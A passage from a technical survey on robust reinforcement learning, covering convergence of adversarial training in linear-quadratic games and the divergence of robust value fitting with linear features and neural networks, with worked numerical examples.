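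For robust decision processes, the number of samples needed also depends on the uncertainty set. Shi, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that, in the worst case, learning a robust policy takes no more samples than ordinary learning if the size of the set is measured by total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability). It can take far more if the size is measured by the chi-square divergence, another common choice. In both cases the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, so learning a table for the two-legged walker would take too many samples to be practical.

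## Linear dynamics and quadratic cost: convergence under conditions

A table can't hold the continuous states of a system such as a pendulum. But if the next state is a linear function of the present one and the cost is quadratic, the best controller is a matrix of fixed size, and control engineers have long had formulas for computing it. Zhang, Hu and Başar used this case to test RARL where the right answer is known. They found that alternating training can fail even there, and proved that a modified version succeeds from a suitable starting point.

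### The linear-quadratic game

The state x is now a vector of numbers, and the system moves in steps:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + C wₜ,

where u is the protagonist's action, w the disturbance, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. Each step costs

xᵀ Q x + uᵀ Ru u − wᵀ Rw w.

The first two terms penalize the protagonist for deviations from zero and for effort. The third penalizes the adversary for the size of its disturbance. If Rw is g² times the identity matrix, this is the H-infinity game with gain bound g. The protagonist minimizes the expected sum over an infinite horizon and the adversary maximizes it, so the signs are reversed relative to returns. The sum has no discount factor, so it generally stays finite only if the state decays to zero.

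Under standard assumptions the game has an equilibrium in which both players use linear rules, u = −K°x and w = −L°x. A learner therefore only has to search for two matrices, K and L. No non-linear disturbance does more damage to K° than L° does, so restricting the adversary to linear rules does not weaken it. With both rules in place, the system multiplies its state by A − BK − CL at every step. The pair (K, L) is stabilizing if all eigenvalues of that matrix have absolute value below 1. Its cost is then the average of x₀ᵀPx₀ over the starting states x₀, where the matrix P solves a linear equation.

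### A non-convex problem without false solutions

Gradient methods work reliably on convex problems, where the average of two good solutions is also good, but the average of two good controllers can fail to stabilize the system. In a system with two state variables, where A = 0 and B is the identity, each step multiplies the state by −K. If the only nonzero entry of K is a 10 in the top right or bottom left corner, every state reaches zero within two steps. The average of these two matrices has a 5 in both corners and makes some states grow fivefold per step. The adversary's matrix L enters the dynamics in the same way, so maximizing over L has the same problem. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, prove that the cost is in general neither convex in K nor concave in L.

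They also prove that a gradient method has no false solutions to stop at. The gradient of the cost with respect to K is

2 [ (Ru + BᵀPB) K − BᵀP(A − CL) ] Σ,

where Σ is the expected sum of xxᵀ over a run. If the starting states vary in every direction, Σ is invertible, so the gradient can vanish only if the bracket does. The gradient for L has the same structure. For a given P, the two brackets are linear equations in K and L. Solving them and inserting the result into the equation for P leaves a generalized Riccati equation with P as its only unknown, and the equilibrium is read off from its solution. The theorem requires that the pair be stabilizing, that P be positive definite, and that CᵀPC − Rw be invertible.

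Zhang, Hu and Başar give an example with one state variable, where A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736. The Riccati equation has two roots, P ≈ 33.97 and P ≈ −0.15. The negative root fails the conditions and corresponds to an unstable system. The positive root gives the equilibrium K° ≈ −5.50 and L° ≈ 0.88.

### A stable controller that the adversary can break

Without control or disturbance, this system multiplies its state by 2.7 at every step. With both players acting, the factor is 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. If there is no disturbance (L = 0), any K between about −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the system stable. K = −4.6 is in this range and gives a factor of 0.63, so it looks like a reasonable controller to start from.

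If the protagonist holds K fixed, the damage done by the worst disturbance follows from another Riccati equation:

P = Q + Kᵀ Ru K + (A − BK)ᵀ P̃ (A − BK), with P̃ = P + PC(Rw − CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP.

K is robustly stabilizing if it is stable without disturbance and this equation has a smallest positive semidefinite solution P for which Rw − CᵀPC is positive definite. The adversary's problem then has a finite answer. With one state variable, P̃ simplifies to Rw·P/(Rw − C²P). At K = −4.6, we have Q + K²Ru = 22.16 and (A − BK)² = 0.3969. Multiplying out gives

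0.0225 P² − 1.749 P + 45.95 = 0.

The discriminant is about 3.06 − 4.14, which is negative, so the equation has no real root and the adversary's problem has no solution.

The adversary's cost formula shows why. Against K = −4.6, a disturbance rule L yields

(22.16 − 2.0736 L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15 L)²)

per unit of x₀². As L rises towards 2.47, the system approaches the edge of stability and the denominator goes to zero. The numerator is still about 9.5 there, so the adversary can raise the cost without limit. When Zhang and colleagues started RARL at this K and let the adversary improve, L moved straight into the unstable region even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. They used exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the failure.

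Robust stability is the same as meeting the gain bound. Here Rw = 1.44², so the gain from the disturbance to the combined state and effort must be below 1.44. For this system the gain is

0.15 √(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|),

which stays below 1.44 for K between about −6.66 and −4.95. This range is less than half as wide as the range of stable controllers.

| Controller | K | Factor per step without disturbance | Gain |
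|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but not robust | −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| Cheapest if there is no adversary | −5.20 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| Equilibrium | −5.50 | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| Smallest possible gain | −6 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Robust starting point used below | −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 |

The game fixes the penalty on disturbances, Rw, and then minimizes cost, so its equilibrium doesn't have the smallest gain. As Rw falls towards 0.91² ≈ 0.83, the equilibrium moves towards K = −6. If Rw is below 0.91², no linear controller meets the bound.

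### How full best responses destabilize the system

Starting from a robustly stabilizing controller removes the difficulty in the adversary's problem but not in the protagonist's. At K = −6.6, the Riccati equation becomes 0.0225P² − 2.925P + 92.40 = 0, with roots of about 54.1 and 75.9. The smaller root is the worst-case cost, and it gives the adversary's best response, L ≈ −2.56. The controller slightly overcorrects, so the state changes sign at every step. The adversary changes the factor that multiplies the state at each step from −0.27 to −0.65, but the system remains stable.

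Now RARL freezes the adversary at L = −2.56 and lets the protagonist improve. The frozen adversary pays 2.0736 × 2.56² ≈ 13.6 per unit of x², which more than covers the protagonist's own state cost of 1. The protagonist faces the cost

(K² − 12.6) / (1 − (2.316 + 0.45K)²).

This is 54.1 at K = −6.6, 4.6 at K = −4 and about −54 at K = −3. It goes to minus infinity as K approaches −2.92, the edge of stability. There is no stationary point on the way, so even very small gradient steps lead to the edge. The protagonist gains by keeping the state large, because a large state increases the adversary's penalty.

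The resulting controller is also unstable without the adversary. At K = −3, the system multiplies its state by 1.35 per step when undisturbed and by 0.97 with the frozen disturbance.

Zhang and colleagues observed this failure when each player made 100 updates per turn. Their simulations converged from robustly stabilizing starting points when each player made a single update per turn or when both players updated simultaneously. Some intermediate numbers of updates per turn also failed. Zhang and colleagues proved no theorem for any of these variants, and they left open which starting conditions simultaneous updates need to converge.

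### Restricting the adversary

Zhang, Yang and Başar gave the first convergence proof, which avoids both failures by restricting L and reversing the loops. For each L, an inner loop finds the protagonist's best response, and an outer loop then improves the adversary. After every outer step, they project L back onto the set where Q − LᵀRwL is positive definite by a fixed margin. The penalty on the adversary's disturbance then never exceeds the protagonist's state cost, so the protagonist can't lower its total cost by making the state large. Its problem becomes an ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, the single-player version of the game, for which gradient descent provably converges.

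The method keeps every pair stabilizing. The average squared length of its projected gradient steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t outer updates. Near the equilibrium, the method converges linearly, meaning the error falls by a constant factor per update.

However, the allowed set has to contain the equilibrium, and in the one-variable example it doesn't. The set requires L² < 1/2.0736, so |L| < 0.69, while L° is 0.88. The projected method would stop at the boundary, where the protagonist's best response is K ≈ −5.44 instead of −5.50. The error is small here, but it shows that the projected method can converge to a point other than the equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and Başar acknowledge that the set may exclude the equilibrium when one of their assumptions fails. They also found that the algorithm converged without the projection in many simulations.

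### The double-loop theorem

Zhang, Hu and Başar remove the projection and put the protagonist back in the outer loop:

1. Start with a robustly stabilizing K₀.
2. For the current Kₙ, start the adversary at L = 0 and improve it until it reaches its best response L(Kₙ).
3. Take one natural-gradient step with the protagonist, Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ − η ∇Σ⁻¹, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to K at the pair (Kₙ, L(Kₙ)).
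4. Return to step 2.

The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary one by Σ⁻¹, which removes the effect of how often each state occurs. By the theorem, if η ≤ 1/(2‖Ru + BᵀP̃B‖), with P̃ computed at K₀, every Kₙ is robustly stabilizing. The sequence then converges to K° at the sublinear rate O(1/N), where N is the number of outer updates. The inner loop converges linearly.

Keeping Kₙ robustly stabilizing is harder than keeping an ordinary controller stable. In the single-player regulator, the cost grows to infinity at the edge of stability, so a method that lowers the cost with small enough steps can't cross the edge. The worst-case cost, however, stays finite at the edge of robust stability. In the one-variable example, it is about 64.7 at K = −6.66 and 48.5 at K = −4.95, and undefined just outside these limits. A step from K = −6.6 to K = −4.95 would lower the cost from 54.1 to 48.5 but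 leave no robustness margin.

The natural gradient avoids this because the matrix P from the old controller also serves as evidence for the new one. Let E = (Ru + BᵀP̃B)K − BᵀP̃A, so that the natural-gradient step is K′ = K − 2ηE. Put K′ into the right-hand side of the Riccati equation, but keep the old P̃. The result is

P − 4η EᵀE + 4η² Eᵀ(Ru + BᵀP̃B)E.

The step-size condition makes the last term at most 2ηEᵀE, so the whole expression is at most P − 2ηEᵀE. The old P therefore satisfies the Riccati inequality for K′, and Rw − CᵀPC is still positive definite. By the bounded real lemma, a standard result that links such inequalities to the gain, K′ also meets the gain bound. The lemma needs a strict inequality, which a small extra perturbation provides. The worst-case cost falls by at least 2ηEᵀE per update. It can't fall below the equilibrium value, so the smallest squared E among N updates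 shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

From K = −6.6, the largest permitted step size is about 0.018. The first step moves K to −5.78 and lowers the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0, compared with 34.0 at the equilibrium. The second step moves K to −5.66 and lowers the cost to 34.3.

This preservation of the gain bound is called implicit regularization because the algorithm does not enforce the bound explicitly. It depends on the update direction as well as the problem. The argument above works for the natural gradient and the related Gauss-Newton direction. The ordinary gradient multiplies E by an extra factor Σ, so the terms no longer combine into a matrix inequality.

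### Searching for the smallest gain directly

The double loop must start from a robustly stabilizing controller. Zhang, Hu and Başar propose finding one by taking any stabilizing controller and lowering its gain until it meets the bound. Starting from K = −4.6, they estimated how the gain responded to small changes in K and adjusted K to reduce it. Once the gain was low enough, even simultaneous updates of both players converged to the equilibrium. They left a proof for this first phase to future work.

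But the gain isn't a smooth function of K. In the one-variable example, its minimum is at K = −6, where the slope jumps from about −0.56 on the left to 0.26 on the right, so the gradient doesn't exist there. The Clarke subdifferential takes the gradient's place for such functions. It is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby slopes, and a point is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. At K = −6 the set is the interval from about −0.56 to 0.26, which contains zero, so the minimum is Clarke stationary.

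Guo and Hu (2022) prove in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* that every Clarke stationary point of the gain is a global minimum. Their proof rewrites the controller as K = MY⁻¹ with a positive definite matrix Y. The requirement that the gain stay below a given number then becomes a linear matrix inequality, whose solutions form a convex set. A straight line from the current controller to the best one in the variables Y and M corresponds to a path in K along which the guaranteed gain falls steadily. Every controller that isn't optimal therefore has a direction in which the gain decreases.

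The algorithm is Goldstein's subgradient method. At each step it takes the gradients within a distance δ of the current K, finds their shortest weighted average, and moves K a distance δ in the opposite direction. The gain falls by at least δ times the length of that average. The gain grows to infinity at the edge of stability, so it acts as a barrier, unlike the worst-case cost at a fixed gain bound. If the step lengths shrink like 1/n and start below the distance to the edge, every controller remains stable and the gain converges to its minimum.

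This result needs only a stable starting point, such as K = −4.6. But Guo and Hu have no bound on how close the gain is to its minimum after a given number of steps. They bound the number of steps needed to make the averaged gradient small, and warn that the gain may still be far from optimal at such a point. The shortest average can also be hard to find exactly, so practical versions sample gradients at random nearby points. These versions keep the asymptotic guarantee, but how many samples they need when the model is unknown is still an open question.

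### Learning without a model

An engineer who knows A, B and C can solve the Riccati equation directly, so a reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked why anyone would train a policy instead. They replied that classical methods are hard to use without a model and scale less well to large systems, whereas a gradient can be estimated from simulated runs. Errors in that estimate can push K across a boundary that the exact step would not cross.

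*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this for runs of fixed length, with a separate matrix K for each time step. The method estimates gradients by changing the matrices slightly and comparing the costs of the resulting runs. The earlier argument for implicit regularization could leave an arbitrarily small safety margin, which is enough for exact gradients but not for estimated ones. Zhang and colleagues establish a uniform margin and use it to give the first proof that policy gradients solve this problem from a finite number of samples while preserving a certain level of robustness throughout.

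Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, close two further gaps in the analysis of the double loop, for an infinite-horizon version of the problem. They prove that the number of updates the inner loop needs does not depend on the outer iteration, and that if the error at each step is small enough, the controller ends in a small neighbourhood of the optimum. Their problem has random Gaussian noise instead of an adversary, but it penalizes the exponential of the accumulated cost, so rare high-cost runs dominate the average. The optimal controller for that criterion is exactly the K° of the game.

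Work from the past two years extends these results to harder learning conditions and to other linear models. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) still assumes, as its title indicates, that the system is already stabilized. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates unknown dynamics while the game is running. Its method builds a confidence set around a least-squares estimate and selects only models for which the Riccati equation has a solution. The bound on regret, the accumulated loss relative to equilibrium play, assumes that the inputs vary enough to reveal every entry of the unknown matrices. The paper leaves a rigorous justification of that assumption to future work.

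In continuous time, *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) allows noise whose strength depends on the state and the actions. It proves that if the first policy in the inner loop stabilizes the system, every later one does too, provided that every growing motion of the system affects the cost. All of these results assume linear dynamics.

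### Linear models of non-linear machines

The same reviewer objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The disturbance w can stand for the difference between a non-linear machine and its linear model. Zhang, Hu and Başar also told the reviewers that one could train a controller for each of several local linear models and join them, but that the joined controller would have no global guarantee.

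For the pendulum from the first section, a linear model near the upright position replaces the gravity term 9.8 sin φ with 9.8φ. The real pendulum moves like the linear one under the disturbance w = 9.8(sin φ − φ). For angles up to 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, this disturbance is at most 0.40 times the angle. By the small gain theorem, a linear controller that keeps the gain from torque to angle below about 2.5 stabilizes the real pendulum, as long as the angle stays in that range. For angles up to 1 radian, the disturbance can reach 1.55 times the angle, so the gain must be below 0.64.

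The condition on the range has to be checked separately, because a large shove can push the pendulum beyond 0.5 radians, where the bound of 0.40 no longer holds and the controller may not bring it back. The approach is even weaker for a walking robot, because its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and a linear model of the leg in the air is badly wrong once the foot lands.

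The argument also covers only the finished controller, whereas the convergence theorem describes gradient steps computed on the linear model. A learner that collects its runs on the non-linear machine follows the gradient of a different cost, and neither the Riccati equation nor the step-size condition holds for that cost. Cui and colleagues' theorem allows for small errors, which suggests that slight non-linearity might do little harm, but it also concerns linear systems.

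### Which properties a neural policy lacks

The proofs draw on several properties at once, and linear dynamics with quadratic costs aren't sufficient by themselves. Zhang, Hu and Başar point to negative results for linear-quadratic games in which one player's loss isn't the other's gain. The double-loop theorem uses the following properties:

| Property used in the proof | Linear system and policy | Neural policy on a non-linear system |
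|---|---|---|
| The worst-case cost can be computed | The Riccati equation gives it | No general formula exists, and a trained adversary may miss the worst case |
| The adversary's search space contains the worst disturbance | A matrix L is enough | The worst rule may lie outside what the adversary's network can express |
| Every relevant stationary point is an equilibrium | The gradient vanishes only where the equilibrium equations hold | The gradient can vanish elsewhere |
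| Robust stability can be tested at the start | One matrix inequality decides it | Certificates exist only for some networks and systems |
| Each update preserves robust stability | The old P also bounds the cost of the new K | The proof supplies no matching step |

Using a network as the controller can create stationary points that are not optimal, even when the system is linear. Suppose the system has one state variable and the controller is K = k₁k₂, a two-layer network with no non-linearity. By the chain rule, the slope of the cost with respect to k₁ is k₂ times its slope with respect to K, and the slope with respect to k₂ is k₁ times its slope with respect to K. Both slopes are therefore zero at k₁ = k₂ = 0, whatever the slope with respect to K. If A = 0.5, this controller is stable and has a finite cost, so gradient descent can stop there even though a nonzero K would have a lower cost.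 A small random change to both weights is enough to escape this point, but larger networks have many more ways for the gradient to vanish.

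## Approximating the worst-case value: from linear features to neural networks

A walking robot has too many states for a table, and its dynamics are too irregular for a Riccati equation. An alternative is to apply the robust Bellman operator repeatedly, each time fitting a function approximator to the new values. If the approximator is linear and there is no adversary, this procedure converges when the data come from the system whose values are being estimated. Adding an adversary can make the estimates grow without limit, even when every reward is zero.

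### Fitting values to a few features

A linear function approximator describes each state s by a short list of fixed numbers φ(s), called its features, and estimates the state's value as φ(s)ᵀw. Learning changes only the weights w. For the pendulum, the features could be the squared angle, the squared speed and their product, which leaves three weights to learn. In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) note that people usually design such features by hand.

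Suppose that one Bellman update produces a target y(s) for every state. No choice of w will usually match all the targets, so the algorithm picks the w that minimizes

Σ d(s) (φ(s)ᵀw − y(s))²,

where d(s) is the share of the data that comes from state s. This weighted least-squares fit is a projection, written Π, onto the set of value lists that the features can express.

For tables, convergence followed because an update shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. A projection can enlarge that error again. For example, suppose a single feature equals 1 in one state and 2 in another, and both states have equal shares of the data and a target of 1. The best fit is w = (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 0.6, which gives the values 0.6 and 1.2. The fit raises the largest value from 1 to 1.2, so with γ = 0.9 the update and the fit together multiply it by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

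This is enough to cause divergence. Suppose that both states always lead to state 2 and all rewards are zero. The target at both states is then 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w, and the fit changes the weight from w to 1.08w. Repeating the update makes the weight grow without bound, although the true values are zero. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used a counterexample of this kind to warn against combining dynamic programming with a plain least-squares fit.

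### Why ordinary evaluation still converges

The estimates diverge because the states get equal shares of the data. A system that always moves to state 2 spends all its time there after the first step, so if the data come from an actual run, the fit only has to match state 2. This requires 2w′ = 1.8w, so the new weight is 0.9w and the estimates converge to zero.

The same holds for any fixed policy without an adversary, if d(s) is the long-run frequency of the policy's visits to s. In the proof, the distance between two value lists v and u is their root-mean-square difference, with each state weighted by d(s).

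1. Apply the Bellman update to both lists. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the expected difference at the next state.
2. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The mean squared difference after the update is therefore at most γ² times the mean squared difference at the next state.
3. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution d as the present one. The update therefore shrinks the distance by at least the factor γ.
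4. The projection can't increase this distance. It drops perpendiculars onto a flat set, and the feet of two perpendiculars are never further apart than the points from which they fall.

Temporal-difference learning uses this without computing the projection. After each observed step from s to s′, it changes w slightly to move φ(s)ᵀw towards r + γφ(s′)ᵀw. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that with linear features w converges with probability 1, even for infinitely many states. They also proved that the method may diverge when the frequencies of states in the data are unrelated to the system's dynamics.

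### What the worst case changes

The third step of the proof fails for robust evaluation. The learner collects its data by running the nominal system, which is the simulator without the worst disturbance, but the target averages over the next states that the worst disturbance would produce. The two distributions therefore differ even when the learner follows the policy it is evaluating.

An example constructed from the same two states shows the effect. All rewards are zero and the features are again 1 and 2. The nominal system stays in state 1, so all data come from there, but the disturbance may push the system to state 2. The worst next value is the smaller of w and 2w, so the fitted update is

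w ← γ · min(w, 2w).

With γ = 0.9 and a negative w, the minimum is 2w, so every update multiplies the weight by 1.8. Without the disturbance, the factor is 0.9.

| Updates | w with the disturbance | w without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −3.24 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −18.9 | −0.59 |
| 10 | −357 | −0.35 |

The robust update converges from w = +1 because the minimum is then w. But a learner that estimates values from noisy rewards can easily produce a small negative w, and the estimates then diverge. The disturbance leads to state 2, whose value the learner only extrapolates and never checks against data. Each update lowers the value of state 1, the features lower the value of state 2 by twice as much, and the next update uses that lower value as the worst case.

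Having some data from state 2 is not enough to fix the problem. If the nominal system moves to state 2 with probability p from either state, and the disturbance can raise this probability to anything up to 1, then for negative w the fitted update multiplies the weight by 1.8(1 + p)/(1 + 3p). This factor falls below 1 only if p exceeds ⅔, meaning that the nominal system already spends more than two-thirds of its time in state 2, where the disturbance would send it.

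### A limit on how much the disturbance may change

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, found a condition under which the projected robust update is a contraction after all. Let P̂ be the transition probabilities of the system that produces the data and π̂ the policy it follows. There must be a number β below 1 such that

γ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′ | s, π̂(s))

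for every allowed P and all states s and s′ that do not end the run. No disturbance may therefore make a transition more than β/γ times as likely as it is in the data.

At each state, two robust targets differ by at most γ times the expected difference in next-state values under some allowed P. The condition bounds this by β times the expected difference under P̂. This bound replaces the step that failed, and because the data follow P̂, the rest of the earlier proof applies with β in place of γ. The fitted values converge, and their root-mean-square error is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best possible fit.

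At γ = 0.95, β/γ is below 1.053, so a disturbance may make any transition at most about 5 per cent more likely. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1 per cent. A transition that never occurs in the data must stay impossible under every disturbance.

Forces violate this condition almost by definition, because a push moves a deterministic simulator to a state it would not otherwise have reached. Random noise in the simulator doesn't help much. If the next speed has a Gaussian distribution and a constant push shifts its mean, the ratio of the pushed density to the original grows without limit in the direction of the push, so even the smallest push violates the condition.

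Training on disturbed data, as RARL does, cannot avoid the problem in general, because the probabilities in any choice of data must sum to 1. Suppose that runs never end and that two allowed disturbances produce next-state distributions with total variation distance D. Summing the condition over all next states gives γ(1 + D) ≤ β < 1. At γ = 0.95, D must stay below about 0.053. If the two disturbances send a deterministic system to two different states, D is 1 and the discount factor γ must be below ½.

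Transitions that end the run are exempt from the condition, which helps in problems where the only decision is when to stop. The exemption does not extend to other states whose values are known exactly. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which the updates can diverge even though the condition fails only at a single state whose value the algorithm does not approximate.

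The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the two-state example it requires p above 0.9, whereas the updates converge for p above ⅔. Tamar and colleagues tested their algorithm on options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price before a deadline. They took the worst case over a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that the price rises. With γ = 0.98 and a large uncertainty set, the test severely violated the condition, but they saw no convergence problems. The robust policy lost the whole investment less often than the ordinary one, but it also made large profits less often.

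We can infer little about robots from those experiments, because the state in the option problem includes the date. The true value of a state therefore depends only on later dates, and errors cannot circulate through a cycle of states. When a controller keeps a pendulum upright, the system keeps returning to the same states, as in the two-state example.

### Approximators that only average

Tamar and colleagues point out that non-overlapping grid tiles, kernel smoothing and nearest-neighbour methods need no such condition. These methods estimate each value as a weighted average of targets. An average never lies outside the range of its inputs, so the fit cannot enlarge the largest error. The contraction argument for tables therefore applies unchanged, whatever the disturbance does.

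If the two states in the example share one value w, the update becomes w ← 0.9w and converges. However, sharing values makes the approximation coarser. A grid also has to cover every region the disturbance can reach, so for the two-legged walker it becomes as unmanageable as a table. Linear features and neural networks need fewer parameters because they extrapolate, but extrapolation also caused the divergence.

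### Learning from nominal runs alone

Tamar and colleagues' algorithm needs a model of the possible transitions because it must solve the inner minimization at each sampled state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020) removed this requirement. Its method evaluates a policy from a single run of the nominal simulator, switches to the policy that picks the best-valued action in each state, and repeats. The method represents every allowed transition distribution as the nominal one plus a perturbation. Since the nominal probabilities are unknown, it uses an approximate set of perturbations, some of which may produce negative "probabilities".

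The guarantee bounds how far the final policies can be from the best robust policy, in terms of how well the features fit the true values. It needs the same condition as before, and it also needs a contraction factor below 1. In the present notation the factor is

(β(2 − λ) + ργ) / (1 − βλ),

where ρ measures the error in the perturbation set, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how many steps the algorithm looks ahead. Multiplying out, the factor is below 1 exactly when 2β + ργ < 1. β must therefore be below ½. The condition on the transitions forces β to be at least γ, so the theorem covers only discount factors below ½. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of its face value, which rules out most control tasks.

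This limit comes at least partly from how the proof bounds its terms. For one-step updates with an exact perturbation set, the operator is the one that Tamar and colleagues study, and they obtain the factor β where the later theorem gives 2β. Panaganti and Kalathil also report that their method learns robust policies in experiments that violate the assumption. On three standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, it handled random actions and changed parameters better than non-robust methods did, and about as well as robust methods that use deep networks.

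The choice of perturbations makes these results harder to interpret. The example is a ball with the same fixed radius for every state and action, so the worst perturbation lowers the target by the same amount everywhere. In a task that never ends, if the values are stored in a table or the features can express a constant, this lowers all estimates equally. The ranking of actions doesn't change, so the resulting policies are the same as those of ordinary policy iteration. In a task that ends when the pole falls, the perturbation acts like a penalty on every step, which can change the policy but doesn't represent any particular force.

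### Assuming linear transitions

Another way to control the projection is to assume a model in which it leaves the exact Bellman update unchanged. In a linear-transition model, the next-state distribution is a mixture of k fixed distributions, and the features φ₁(s, a), …, φₖ(s, a) are the mixing weights. For any value list v, the expected next value is then the sum over i of φᵢ(s, a) times the average of v under distribution i. If the reward is also linear in the features, so is the exact Bellman update, and the fit introduces no error.

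The robust version keeps this property if the adversary changes the k distributions separately, instead of the transitions at each state. The worst expected value is then the sum over i of φᵢ(s, a) times the worst average of v under distribution i, which is still linear in the features. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as it does for a table.

A force on a robot rarely fits this description. The adversary cannot push the robot in one state without also changing the transitions from every other state that uses the same distributions. The model must also describe nominal motion as a mixture of a few fixed distributions, but a robot moves only a short distance in each time step, so its next state depends closely on its present one. A mixture needs roughly one distribution for each small region to reproduce this, so k grows as fast as the number of tiles in a grid.

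### A guarantee for every discount factor

In *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) prove a bound without assuming that the projected update is a contraction or that the transitions have a special form. The learner observes one continuing run of an unknown nominal system with finitely many states. The adversary may choose any next-state distribution within chi-square distance δ of the nominal one.

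The first difficulty is to estimate the worst case from one observed next state. For the chi-square distance, the worst expected next value equals

max over η of ( η − √(1 + δ) · √E[(η − v(s′))₊²] ),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. One sample gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation, but the square root of that sample is not an unbiased estimate of the root. If a quantity is 0 or 4 with equal probability, the root of its average is 1.41, while the average of its roots is 1. Mandal and colleagues use the identity

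√z = min over u > 0 of ( z/(2u) + u/2 ).

The expectation is no longer under a root, so a single sample is enough once the algorithm also learns u. The algorithm represents η, u and the values by formulas with adjustable parameters. A small lower limit on u keeps the updates stable but adds a known bias.

The second difficulty is the projection. The algorithm freezes its current value estimate for a long block of steps, learns the worst-case target for it, fits the features to that target, and then replaces the estimate. The analysis compares each block with an exact robust update, which shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. The fit adds its own error. Let E be the largest error the fit can make, at any state and action, on one robust update of any value estimate the algorithm might hold. After many blocks with plenty of data, E contributes at most E/(1 − γ) to the final error. The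 approximations of η and u contribute similar terms.

This bound holds for every γ below 1, but the error can still be large when the features are bad. In the two-state example, let the nominal system move to state 2 with probability 0.01, and let δ be 99, which is just enough for the disturbance to make that move certain. The algorithm assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and clips all values to between −10 and 10 when γ = 0.9. Starting from w = −1, even with unlimited data, the estimates fall to about −8.8 and −10 and stay there. E is about 4.9, so the bound allows an error of 49, although clipping already limits the error to 10. Mandal and colleagues stress that E can be large even if the features represent the true solution exactly, as they do here with w = 0.

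When the approximation is good enough, the number of steps needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. The chi-square set also excludes transitions that never occur under the nominal model. It includes models where existing gusts or actuator failures are more frequent, but none with a push that the simulator never produces.

### How errors accumulate

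Suppose that an algorithm avoids divergence and evaluates every robust policy to within δ at every state, where δ is now an accuracy instead of a radius. Choosing actions by slightly wrong values can produce a worse policy. Each round of policy iteration shrinks the distance to the optimum by γ but can add up to 2γδ/(1 − γ). In the limit, the policy's worst-case return is within

2γδ / (1 − γ)²

of the best, a bound that Tamar and colleagues carried over from ordinary to robust policy iteration. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 7.6, out of a largest possible return of 20. At γ = 0.99 it is 198, nearly twice the largest possible return.

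Perolat, Scherrer, Piot and Pietquin extended this kind of analysis to zero-sum Markov games in 2015. In games the algorithm makes a second error, because it solves the one-step minimax problem only approximately. If the values are accurate to within ε and the minimax solutions to within ε′, the resulting policy is within (2γε + ε′)/(1 − γ)² of optimal. A trained adversary that misses the worst disturbance contributes to ε′.

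They also measured average errors instead of maximum errors. This suits function approximators because a least-squares fit controls only the average error over the data. Converting an average error into a guarantee requires a factor for how much more often the system can visit a state in later play than it did in the data. For example, the average error can be 0.01 even when the error is 1 at a state that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The system might seldom reach that state under an ordinary policy, but an adversary that can push it there can make it incur the error at every step. Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem contains factors of the same kind and assumes they are finite.

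### Neural networks without an adversary

Replacing linear features with a neural network invalidates another step of the convergence proof, even without disturbances. The value lists that linear features can express form a flat set, and projecting two targets onto a flat set never increases the distance between them. The value lists that a network can express form a curved set, so the best fits to two targets can be further apart than the targets themselves. For example, suppose a formula with one parameter θ assigns the values θ and θ² to two states. The targets (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2) are 0.2 apart, but their best fits are about (1.24, 1.54) and (−1.24, 1.54), which are 2.48 apart, or about twelve times as far. Gradient training may also fail to find the best fit.

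Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that temporal-difference learning can diverge for this reason. Their example has three states in a ring. At each step, the system either stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability ½, and all rewards are zero. When the three values add up to zero, they can be drawn as a point in a plane. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman update rotates this point by 60 degrees around the origin and shrinks its distance from the origin to 45 per cent of what it was.

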